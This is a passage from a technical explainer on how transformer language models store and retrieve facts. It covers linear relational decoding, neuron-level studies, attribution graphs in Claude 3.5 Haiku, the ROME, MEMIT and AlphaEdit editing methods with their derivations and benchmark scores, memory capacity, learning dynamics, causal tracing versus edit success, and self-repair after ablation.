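They also ran the formula backwards to test whether the model uses this linear structure. To change Miles Davis's instrument to the guitar, they took o′ from a prompt about Cat Stevens and changed the subject's vector by

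Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

In practice they used an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions of W. When they chose the settings that made the edits work best, the edits' success correlated strongly (0.84) across relations with how well the formula predicted the model's answers. But the edits usually succeeded more often than the predictions did, so an edit can work even where the formula poorly describes the whole computation.

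The differences between relations persist in newer models. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found that the formula matched OLMo-3-7B's answers for 87.5% of capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. They then tried to predict these scores without using the relation. They averaged Jacobians from the neutral prompt "{} is known for", filled in with entities of the same type, and applied the average to each subject's vector. The higher the result ranked the model's eventual answers for a relation, the better the linear formula tended to work for it, with a correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations.

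So linear decoding seems to work mainly when the subject's vector already makes the answer prominent. The number of possible answers also matters. There are only two for a name's gender, so the formula can do well even if the vector doesn't make gender prominent. For people's universities, the model's first token was just "University" in 54 of 91 cases, and matching that token doesn't require identifying the university.

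### Looking for the lookup in individual neurons

The linear formula starts from an enriched subject vector and doesn't explain how the early layers produce it. *Fact Finding* tried to explain this neuron by neuron, using about 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. It reduced the relevant part of Pythia-2.8B to five MLP layers. Their input was the sum of a vector for the first name and one for the surname, and their output indicated the sport. This model was right for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

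A sum of two names isn't enough to identify a person. Suppose a neuron gives each name a score and becomes active when the total exceeds a threshold. If it responds to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, it must also respond to at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, because the two mismatched names have the same combined score as the two real ones. The layers need a nonlinear step that detects a particular first name together with a particular surname.

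Google DeepMind first tested whether individual neurons detect such combinations in one step and then output everything the model knows about the person. Three results contradicted this:

- Cutting the connections between the five MLP layers reduced performance, so later layers build on the results of earlier ones.
- For nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another.
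- In neurons that directly affected the extracted sport, typically only about 23% of the response to the name combination arose in the neuron itself. The rest was already in its input.

The team then tested whether the first few layers scramble each name into a distinctive code, which later layers look up. If so, a probe for the sport should perform at chance until the lookup begins. Instead, its accuracy improved fairly smoothly across the layers, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5. The layers partly broke up the additive structure of the names, so a mixture of scrambling and lookup remains possible, but the team found this possibility very hard to test.

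One neuron was fairly easy to interpret. It activated more strongly for a baseball player than for another athlete about 89% of the time, and replacing its activation with the average value made the model worse at predicting baseball. But it also responded to the word "External" in "External links", so even this neuron has no single meaning.

The team concluded that they had mostly failed to find a readable algorithm, and there may not be one. An athlete's name gives little indication of the sport, so the network has to memorize the pairs individually, and nothing in training leads it to arrange them in a way that people can follow. The team suggested treating the early layers as a lookup table and studying its outputs. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) also found that enrichment in two newer models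 usually takes several layers, often with gaps between them.

### Recall in two steps

Some questions require a model to recall one fact to find another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. The model answers "Austin". It might first work out that the state is Texas, or have memorized a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

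"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" studies Claude 3.5 Haiku using a trained replacement for its MLP layers, made up of 30 million features. Each feature is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a recognizable concept, such as Texas. An attribution graph shows how much each active feature contributes to the others and to the answer. In the graph for a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for saying the name of a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to "Austin", so the model uses both routes.

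The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

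The swap is the strongest of these tests, because it predicts a specific new answer. It shows that the representation of the state influences the answer, but it doesn't measure how much the direct route contributes. The effects on other features are weaker evidence, since the method guarantees some of them in the layers where the experimenters intervene. Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from those successes.

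### Known and unknown names

They also investigated what determines whether the model attempts an answer. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball", but when asked the same about Michael Batkin, it apologizes and says it can't find a record of him.

When a user asks the assistant something, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. A name the model recognizes activates known-entity features, which suppress both groups of features. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-entity features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Suppressing similar features in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced an uncertain reply, such as "Hypothetical".

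Activating the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. The interventions that did work had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which suggests that other components contribute to the decision.

A model can also recognize a name without knowing the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Some known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The model had apparently recognized Karpathy's name and tried to answer without a correct paper to recall.

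## How MLP weights can hold facts

Tracing suggests that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in MLP layers at the subject's last token. If these layers store the facts, the facts must be in their weights. One common account treats an MLP layer as a memory that pairs keys with values. A key represents something in the input, such as a subject, and its value is what the layer adds to the residual stream in response.

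Leaving out bias terms and normalization, an MLP layer computes:

- k = f(W_in x)
- v = Wk

Here x is the vector at one token position, W_in is the first matrix, f is the nonlinear function, and W is the second matrix. At the last token of "Space Needle", k would identify the Space Needle, and v would contain some of its properties, such as its location in Seattle.

### One neuron or many

The entries of k are the activations of the layer's neurons. There are typically four times as many neurons as entries in x, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Multiplying W by k adds up the columns of W, each weighted by one neuron's activation:

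v = k₁w₁ + k₂w₂ + k₃w₃ + …

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) treated each neuron as a separate memory. A neuron's key is its row of W_in, which determines which inputs activate the neuron, and its value is its column of W. They studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them.

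The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 65% to 80% of the passages fit a pattern. In lower layers, the passages often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes". In upper layers, they more often shared a topic, such as TV shows.

The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each value into vocabulary scores and checked whether its top word matched the next word in the passage that most activated the neuron. The words almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. The match rate rose to only 3.5% in the upper layers, though this was far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron, so the prediction came from a combination of neurons.

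Meng and colleagues instead model W as a linear associative memory. In their account, the key is the whole vector k, so a fact can depend on thousands of neurons, and no single neuron needs to have a meaning.

### Deriving the rank-one edit

Meng and colleagues tested this account by writing false facts into GPT-2 XL, such as the Space Needle being in Paris. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes the matrix W of one middle MLP layer. It needs a key k* that represents the subject and a value v* that leads the model to the new answer.

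The vector k* is the average of the neurons' activations at the last subject token over 50 texts. Each text is the subject's name preceded by a short random passage that the model generated.

With the model's weights fixed, they used gradient descent to find a vector v* that makes the model predict "Paris" when v* replaces the layer's output at that token. The search also penalizes changes to the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

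The remaining step is to find a new matrix Ŵ that returns v* for k* and disturbs the existing memories as little as possible:

1. Let the columns of K be the existing keys and the columns of V their values. Assume that training found the W that minimizes the squared error ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives WKKᵀ = VKᵀ.
2. Ŵ must minimize the same error subject to Ŵk* = v*. The method of Lagrange multipliers gives ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ, where Λ is an unknown vector.
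3. Write C for KKᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ. Since C is symmetric, and assuming it is invertible, **Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ**.
4. Multiplying both sides by k* gives v* = Wk* + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*. The product (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* is a single number, so **Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)**.

The added matrix has rank one because it is a column vector times a row vector. The keys that training stored are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from the model's activations on a sample of Wikipedia text.

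### A worked example of spillover

Real keys have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show how an edit affects other subjects. Suppose that C is the identity matrix and that every key has length 1. The edit then changes the output for any key k by

(k* · k)(v* − Wk*)

The vector v* − Wk* is the correction required for the edited subject. The edit also adds this vector to the output for every other subject, scaled by the dot product of that subject's key with k*.

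Suppose the layer outputs two numbers, the first supporting "Seattle" and the second supporting "Paris", and that it outputs (1, 0) for both the Space Needle and another Seattle landmark. The edit should change the Space Needle's output to (0, 1), so the correction is (−1, 1). The other landmark has the key (1, 0).

| Space Needle's key k* | Share of the correction at (1, 0) | Space Needle after the edit | Other landmark after the edit |
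|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.6) |

When the keys are perpendicular, the other landmark's output doesn't change, but when they overlap, it shifts by 0.6 of the correction, which is enough to favour "Paris". Subjects that the model represents similarly are likely to have overlapping keys, so an edit to one can also change the output for the others.

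The matrix C reduces this spillover. Suppose many existing keys point in the other landmark's direction, so that C's top left entry is 4 instead of 1. With k* = (0.6, 0.8), C⁻¹k* is (0.15, 0.8), and the other landmark's share of the correction falls to 0.15/0.73, or about 0.21. The other landmark's output becomes roughly (0.79, 0.21), which still favours "Seattle".

### How well single edits work

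Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false facts to insert. They report three scores, each based on whether the new answer or the original one is more probable:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model prefers the new answer.
- The paraphrase score is the same share for reworded prompts.
- Specificity is the share of prompts about related subjects, for which the original answer is true, where the model still prefers it.

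These are the results for GPT-2 XL, in percent:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

In GPT-J, ROME scored 99.9, 99.1 and 78.9. The last figure is specificity, which was 83.0 before the edit. These scores change only when the edit reverses which of the two answers is more probable. For related subjects, the right answer's average margin fell more noticeably, from 7.3 to 5.2 percentage points.

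The edits also affected longer texts. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine. It still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, as it had before the edit.

Knowledge Neurons picks out individual neurons that seem relevant to a fact and changes their weights. Its low efficacy is only weak evidence that a fact depends on many neurons. The method was originally developed for BERT, a different type of model, and may have picked the wrong neurons.

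### Writing a fact and finding an old one

A successful ROME edit shows that one MLP matrix can hold an association in a form the rest of the model can use. The edited model gives the new answer even when the prompt is reworded, and it mostly keeps its old answers for related subjects, so the key k* must identify the subject fairly specifically.

A successful edit doesn't show that the matrix held the original fact. Gradient descent optimized v* to make the later layers produce "Paris", regardless of what they would otherwise have produced. The correction may therefore override a fact stored in other layers or in attention heads. Edits can also succeed in layers where causal tracing finds little effect.

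The key represents only the subject, not the relation, so the layer adds the correction whenever the Space Needle comes up, including in questions about its height. The edit also works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same statement with Seattle first, so changing both takes two edits.

The old answer may also survive in the model. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts and then on sentences that gave new answers to the same questions. The models switched to generating the new answers, but they accepted both answers when asked whether a statement was true. The new sentences never said that the old answers were false. The study used ordinary fine-tuning, so the result may not carry over to ROME, but it shows that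 a change in the generated answer doesn't prove the old fact is gone.

### Thousands of edits

ROME inserts one fact at a time. When Meng and colleagues applied it repeatedly to GPT-J in their follow-up work, it performed well up to 10 edits but was already degrading at 32. Their new method, MEMIT, inserts a whole batch of facts together. Let the columns of K₁ be the new keys, and the columns of R the corrections they need. MEMIT changes W by

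Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

This minimizes the total error over old and new memories without requiring the new ones to be stored exactly. C₀ plays the same role as C in ROME but includes a factor that sets how strongly old memories are protected.

In GPT-J, MEMIT spreads the change over layers 3 to 8. For each new answer, it first finds the vector at layer 8 that would produce that answer. It then changes layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference between the current vector and this target, recomputes the activations, changes layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and continues through layer 8.

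| GPT-J on CounterFact | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| 10,000 ROME edits, one by one | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| 10,000 MEMIT edits in one batch | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

ROME's scores near 50% suggest that the edits have broken the model, since each score compares two answers and random choice would be right about half the time. After only a few edits, ROME generalized to new wordings better than MEMIT, probably because ROME stores each new pair exactly.

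### Damage from repeated edits

Batch editing requires all the new facts to be available at once, but in practice they arrive over time. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore made 10,000 edits one at a time. Methods that ignored earlier edits typically failed after a few hundred.

They attribute this to growth in the edited weights, and derived upper limits on the size of the matrix after t edits:

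- If each update ignores the earlier edits, the size can grow in proportion to t.
- If each update protects the keys of earlier edits, it can grow in proportion to log t.
- If each update gives the same matrix as one batch containing all the edits so far, the growth stays below a fixed limit.

The measured growth followed the same order. Liu and colleagues made their update equivalent to a batch update by keeping a running sum of the keys. The equivalence is exact when only one layer is edited, but may fail when edits to one layer change the inputs to the next.

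With this method, Qwen3-8B still gave the new answer for 91.3% of CounterFact edits after 10,000 steps, and it largely kept its scores on general language tests. But it gave the new answer for only 49.0% of reworded prompts and kept its original output for only 8.8% of unrelated prompts. The last two figures were already low after 1,000 edits, at 54.4% and 11.3%, so limiting the growth of the weights did not make the edits precise. The scores are based on the model's top answer, which is a stricter test than comparing two answers.

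*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) replicates another method meant to limit damage. AlphaEdit restricts each update to directions that a sample of existing keys doesn't use. In the worked example, this would reduce the other landmark's share of the correction to zero. Suresh and Hariharan made edits in batches of 100 and matched the original efficacy, paraphrase and specificity scores after 2,000 edits. In Llama3-8B, for example, efficacy was 99.3%, compared with 98.9% in the original study.

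After 5,000 edits, efficacy was between 48% and 49% in all four models tested, again close to chance. After 10,000, it was back up to 97.8% in GPT-J and 69.4% in Llama3-8B. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't tell whether GPT-J had really recovered or the evaluation was flawed. Llama3-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 over the 10,000 edits.

In the replication, edited models also generated incoherent text, even when their probability scores matched those in the original study. Fixing a suspected bug in the text generation code did not solve the problem, and its cause is still unknown. Efficacy and specificity scores alone can therefore miss serious damage to a model.

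The method also failed on some newer designs. In Gemma2-2B, its efficacy was only 45.3%, possibly because this model normalizes the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which would rescale the correction.

### How many facts fit in a matrix

Interference between keys also limits how many facts a matrix can store. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, calculated this limit for random keys and answers. Suppose each key e and answer u is a random unit vector with d entries, and the matrix is the sum of the products ueᵀ for all stored pairs.

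Given one of the keys, this matrix adds about 1 to the score of the right answer. Each of the other N − 1 pairs adds an error of about 1/d, because the error is the product of two dot products between random vectors, each around 1/√d. The errors have random signs, so together they come to about √N/d. The right answer should stand out as long as N is well below d², the number of entries in the matrix.

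With d = 1,000, that limit is around a million facts, divided by a logarithmic factor. Perpendicular keys would avoid the interference, but only 1,000 of them fit into 1,000 dimensions. The matrix can hold more facts than it has dimensions because the right answer only has to score highest, which leaves room for small errors in the output vector. The million-fact estimate assumes that every key has a different answer. When many keys share answers, a purely linear memory can hold as few as d facts.

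Nichani and colleagues also proved that the capacity of a two-layer MLP grows nearly in proportion to its number of parameters, and small trained memories behaved as predicted. They proved that a one-layer transformer can answer every question in a synthetic recall task if either its MLP or its attention heads have enough parameters. The heads can store the facts in their value matrices, which transform the information a head copies. Capacity alone therefore doesn't explain why GPT-2 XL seems to rely on its MLP layers. The proof is also consistent with the finding by Geva, Bastings and colleagues that some attention heads hold facts.

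*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li that trained language models hold about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 2 gigabytes.

### How training writes facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The researchers tested each model with sentence templates it had not seen for that person, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing sentences.

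Learning went through three phases. The models quickly learned how common each answer was, such as how many people were born in Shanghai. Their performance then stayed flat for a period almost proportional to the number of people. They began to learn facts about individuals only after this plateau.

During the plateau, the models were learning where to attend. Zucchet and colleagues showed this by training a new model while forcing it to use attention patterns saved from an earlier one. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained model, because they focused on the words for the attribute and put too little weight on the person's name. Once attention connects the answer to the name, errors in the answer can change the weights that process the name, and the MLP layers can start to store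 facts.

As soon as the models could recall facts about individuals, they began to give confident wrong answers about people who weren't in the training data. This is expected of an associative memory, since the product Wk gives an output for any key, including one the memory never stored.

Fine-tuning on new people damaged the models' existing memories. Performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, when the models had learned very little about the new ones. The attention patterns barely changed, and a small MLP without any attention showed the same behaviour, so the damage probably came from overwriting in the MLP layers. Mixing the old biographies into the new data helped only partly.

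Some of this lost knowledge may survive in a weaker form. When Davidson and colleagues trained their models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to generate the earlier answers collapsed, but they could still often recognize whether a given answer was right. During the original learning, the models had also learned to recognize correct answers before they could generate them.

### Model size and topic frequency

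If stored facts interfere with one another, a model should recall more when it has more parameters, and should recall frequently repeated facts best. Smith and colleagues tested this by asking models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated system checked whether the references existed, another model judged their relevance, and the two scores together gave a quality between 0 and 1. Smith and colleagues fitted the formula

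quality = σ(α log₁₀P + β log₁₀S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a proxy for how often the topic appears in the training data. σ is a sigmoid, a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle.

Across 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the formula explained about 60% of the variation in quality (R² = 0.599). Model size alone explained 42.1%, and topic frequency added 17.8%. The fitted values were α = 1.48 and β = 0.46, so a tenfold increase in model size had about the same effect as a 1,600-fold increase in the number of works on a topic.

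The fit doesn't show that frequency causes better recall. Smith and colleagues had no access to the training data, and larger models may differ in the quality of their data. A topic with more papers also contains more separate facts to learn, and the formula doesn't distinguish this from more repetition of the same facts. The tests covered only references in English, so the values of α and β may differ for other kinds of knowledge.

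Citation counts are further evidence that repetition matters. The median reference that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations. For the 405-billion-parameter version, the median was 806, so the larger model also recalled papers that other authors mention less often.

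## Whether a fact has one location

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide which layers to edit. For GPT-J, they chose layer 6 based on the average trace, and it became ROME's default. The choice assumes that tracing finds where a model stores a fact and that editing works best there. If both assumptions hold, editing layer 17 should work better on facts whose traces peak at that layer than on facts whose traces peak elsewhere.

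### Tracing results and edit success

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, examined where GPT-J stores facts, using 652 CounterFact statements that the model completes correctly. Many of these facts seemed to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20.

For each fact, they used ROME to insert a false answer, trying nine layers between 1 and 28 one at a time. They scored an edit by how much of the possible gain in the false answer's probability it achieved:

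rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

An edit that raises the false answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.49/0.98, or 0.5. The tracing effect at a layer is the share of the lost probability that comes back after restoring five MLP layers around it.

At layer 6, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. In regressions over all the facts and layers, Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

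These scores leave little variation for tracing to explain. ROME averaged 99% at layer 6 and over 96% at every other tested layer except the last, layer 28, so much of the variation is probably the difference between that layer and the rest. Scores on reworded prompts are a fairer test, because the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of their variation. Tracing still explained only another 2.4 percentage points.

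The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and for a localization method that sets activations to zero. Another possible explanation is that most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of the storage. Hase and colleagues tested this explanation on 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing added 0.2 points for these facts.

Causal tracing helped to choose the token at which to edit, since ROME works better on average at the subject's last token, where the early site is, than at other tokens. But one can't tell from the trace of a particular fact which layer to edit.

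Average traces can be more informative, depending on the model. Park and Jo compared tracing effects with edit success across windows of layers in two diffusion models. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits still worked in layers whose tracing effects had faded. Some editing methods, such as *Moir* (2026), still use tracing to select layers, while *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes gradients instead.

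### Making editing more like tracing

Tracing involves hiding the subject and trying to restore the true answer, while ROME leaves the subject visible and inserts a false one. Hase and colleagues designed four altered editing problems to find out whether these differences explain the mismatch. They tested each one with ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning of one or five layers.

In their example, the prompt asks where the Autonomous University of Madrid is. The last column shows the most that tracing added to the explained variation with any of the four methods, in percentage points:

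| Editing problem | Subject in the prompt | Goal of the edit | Added by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the usual problem) | Visible | Raise "Sweden" | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | Visible | Raise the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | Visible | Lower "Spain" | 0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | Visible | Raise "Spain" | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | Hidden by noise | Raise "Spain" | 3.2 |

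Fact Forcing shows the clearest link, and only with fine-tuning. With ROME and MEMIT, tracing added less than one point even there.

The comparison suggests that the noise is responsible for Fact Forcing's stronger link to tracing. Fact Amplification has the same goal but keeps the subject visible, and its link is weaker. Whether an edit raises or lowers the probability of the true answer also makes little difference. This makes sense because when noise hides the subject, an edit has to supply missing information, as a restored activation does. When the subject is visible, the edit has to compete with an answer the model can already produce.

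Even for Fact Forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. Tracing did not help with Fact Erasure, which is more surprising because knowing where a fact is stored should help with removing it.

### What a successful edit shows

When editing a component changes a behaviour in the expected way, researchers take this as evidence that the component is responsible for the behaviour. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this reasoning on truthfulness instead of factual recall. They used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B. Adding a simple vector to these heads' outputs made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

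Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. With these optimized edits, the random heads often worked as well as the selected ones, and both came close to the results of fine-tuning the whole model. They also tested 24 heads individually. Five worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

The selected heads looked special only because the simple edit was far from the best available. The same doubt applies to ROME's optimized edits, although this experiment didn't involve MLP layers or stored facts.

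Location may matter more for whether the old answer can come back. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that methods which measure only the final output tend to find components that extract and format answers. Editing those components could leave the fact itself in place. They looked instead for the MLP layers that add the fact to the subject's vector:

- For facts about athletes, they chose the layers where a probe's accuracy at predicting the sport rose fastest.
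- For CounterFact, they found the components that directly affect the answer's logit, and then the MLP layers that contribute most through those components.

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the same number of parameters at each kind of location in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Edits to the lookup layers held up better when the question was rewritten as multiple choice. They also held up better when the researchers retrained the models on the original answers for half of the edited facts and checked whether the original answers for the other half returned. Edits at locations chosen by causal tracing often did no better than updating the whole model.

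This is compatible with the results of Hase and colleagues, who measured how well an edit produces the new answer. Guo and colleagues also measured how easily the old answer can be recovered, and found that it is harder to recover after edits at some locations than at others.

The best place to teach a model a new fact may be yet another location. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained small sets of added weights in selected layers of Llama-3.1-8B and kept the original weights fixed. On direct and reworded questions about new facts, accuracy was 32.4% with the added weights in early layers, 52.1% in late layers and 89.6% in all layers. Training late layers also generalized better than training early ones in all five models tested. They caution that effective training in a layer doesn't show that the model stores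 its facts there.

### Finding a minimal path

Restoring a clean vector can't show which earlier layers were needed to build it. Hochman and colleagues looked for a minimal attribute path, a set of layers that is enough to produce the right answer but stops working if any layer is removed. They used pairs of prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which continues with "German", and the same prompt about Bill Gates, which continues with "English". The search has three parts:

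1. **Lock.** They copy Merkel's vectors after one layer into all later layers, so that the model does no further processing at her name. The earliest layer at which it still answers "German" sets the upper limit for the path.
2. **Isolate.** To test a candidate path of layers 4 and 8, they feed the original token vectors for Merkel's name straight into layer 4, and the output of layer 4 straight into layer 8. The skipped layers receive the vectors for Bill Gates, so any information that later words read from them favours "English".
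3. **Search greedily.** Starting from the token vectors, they make the longest jump that still gives "German". They repeat this from the layer they reach, and stop when locking its output gives the right answer.

In their illustration, locking works at layer 9. A jump from the token vectors to layer 5 produces "English", but a jump to layer 4 produces "German". The next jump reaches layer 8.

To find an alternative path, they run the search again without the early upper limit. This allows longer jumps into deeper layers. They tested both searches on 2,000 correctly completed CounterFact prompts for each model, all with one-token answers:

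| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average layer by which the answer is available | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average path length, counting the token vectors as one step | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average last layer of the alternative path | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |

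Most paths need several layers, which is strong evidence against the idea that one layer retrieves the whole fact. But about two thirds of the LLaMA paths consist of the first few layers in order, and only Qwen's paths typically skip layers.

The last layer of a path doesn't always hold everything the model needs. When Hochman and colleagues kept the final vector and replaced everything before it with the Gates vectors, the model failed on 44.5% of LLaMA's original paths and 56.1% of Qwen's. In these cases, the model also needed information from earlier layers on the path to process later words.

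An alternative path counts as different even if it shares some layers with the original. For about a third of the prompts, Hochman and colleagues could also build a working path by joining the start of the original to the end of the alternative. Their greedy search tries only some combinations, so many more paths may exist.

They also point out that the alternative paths may not operate in normal runs and could be leftovers from training. How deep these paths go depends partly on the experiment. When the skipped layers received the path's own latest vector instead of the Gates vectors, LLaMA's alternative paths ended at layer 17.7 on average instead of 13.9, and their length changed little.

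A layer can be necessary without storing any part of the fact. It might only convert the subject's vector into a form that the next layer can use. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge this role but still conclude that models store knowledge across many layers. Their experiments support distributed processing more directly than distributed storage.

### How few components can produce an answer

Oskin (2026) argues in *Through the Looking Glass* that the mechanisms are compact. Oskin measures how much each MLP neuron and each channel of an attention head contributes to the predicted token's logit. Summing the absolute values of these contributions makes a prediction seem to depend on thousands of components, because many of the contributions cancel out. Dozens are enough when the contributions are measured against the net total.

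In a 12-layer model, eight components at the last position were enough, on average, to produce the same prediction when all the others there were set to zero. Eight random components were not enough for any of 115 predictions. In twelve models from other developers, the number of components needed ranged from 2 to 16.

This is compatible with the long paths that Hochman and colleagues found. Oskin removed components only at the position of the prediction, where attention could still read from intact earlier positions. Many layers may have already processed the subject at those earlier positions, leaving only a few components to extract the answer.

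Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, also found that the model does different work at the two positions. They replaced MLP layers with trained features and selected those that contributed most to a recalled answer. More than 75% of the selected features were at the subject's last token, in shallow layers, or at the prompt's last token, in deeper layers. The model may therefore extract a fact in a compact step even if looking it up takes many layers.

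### Self-repair after a component is removed

Alternative routes also affect ablation experiments, in which researchers remove a component or replace its output to see how much the model depends on it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes an early example in GPT-2 small. When researchers disabled the heads that copy the right name in sentences about two people, backup heads that don't normally copy the name started copying it.

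McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in factual recall. They used 1,209 CounterFact prompts and a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. For each layer, they compared two measurements:

- its direct effect, meaning what its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer;
- the drop in that logit when they replaced its output with outputs from other prompts.

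For most layers and prompts, removing a layer lowered the top answer's logit by less than the layer's direct effect, even though later layers also lost the information it supplied. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late MLP layers, which normally reduce this logit, reduced it less. When a middle layer was removed, these changes together offset about 70% of the loss.

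When one attention layer is disabled, others can have a larger effect on the model's output. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. They found it in a model trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and had been proposed as a cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give an example in which a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair makes up the other 0.3, so the ablation shows less than half of the head's direct contribution. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes removing a head even raised the right answer's logit.

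Some self-repair happens without a backup component. Before computing logits, the model divides its final vector by a measure of the vector's size. Removing a head often makes the vector smaller, so this division makes the remaining contributions larger. Suppose the right answer's logit is 10 and the removed head contributed 0.5. If the other contributions grow by 2%, the new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

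In the intact model, a later neuron may also cancel part of a head's contribution. If the head adds 1 to a logit and the neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Self-repair therefore doesn't prove that the model has a second copy of the fact.

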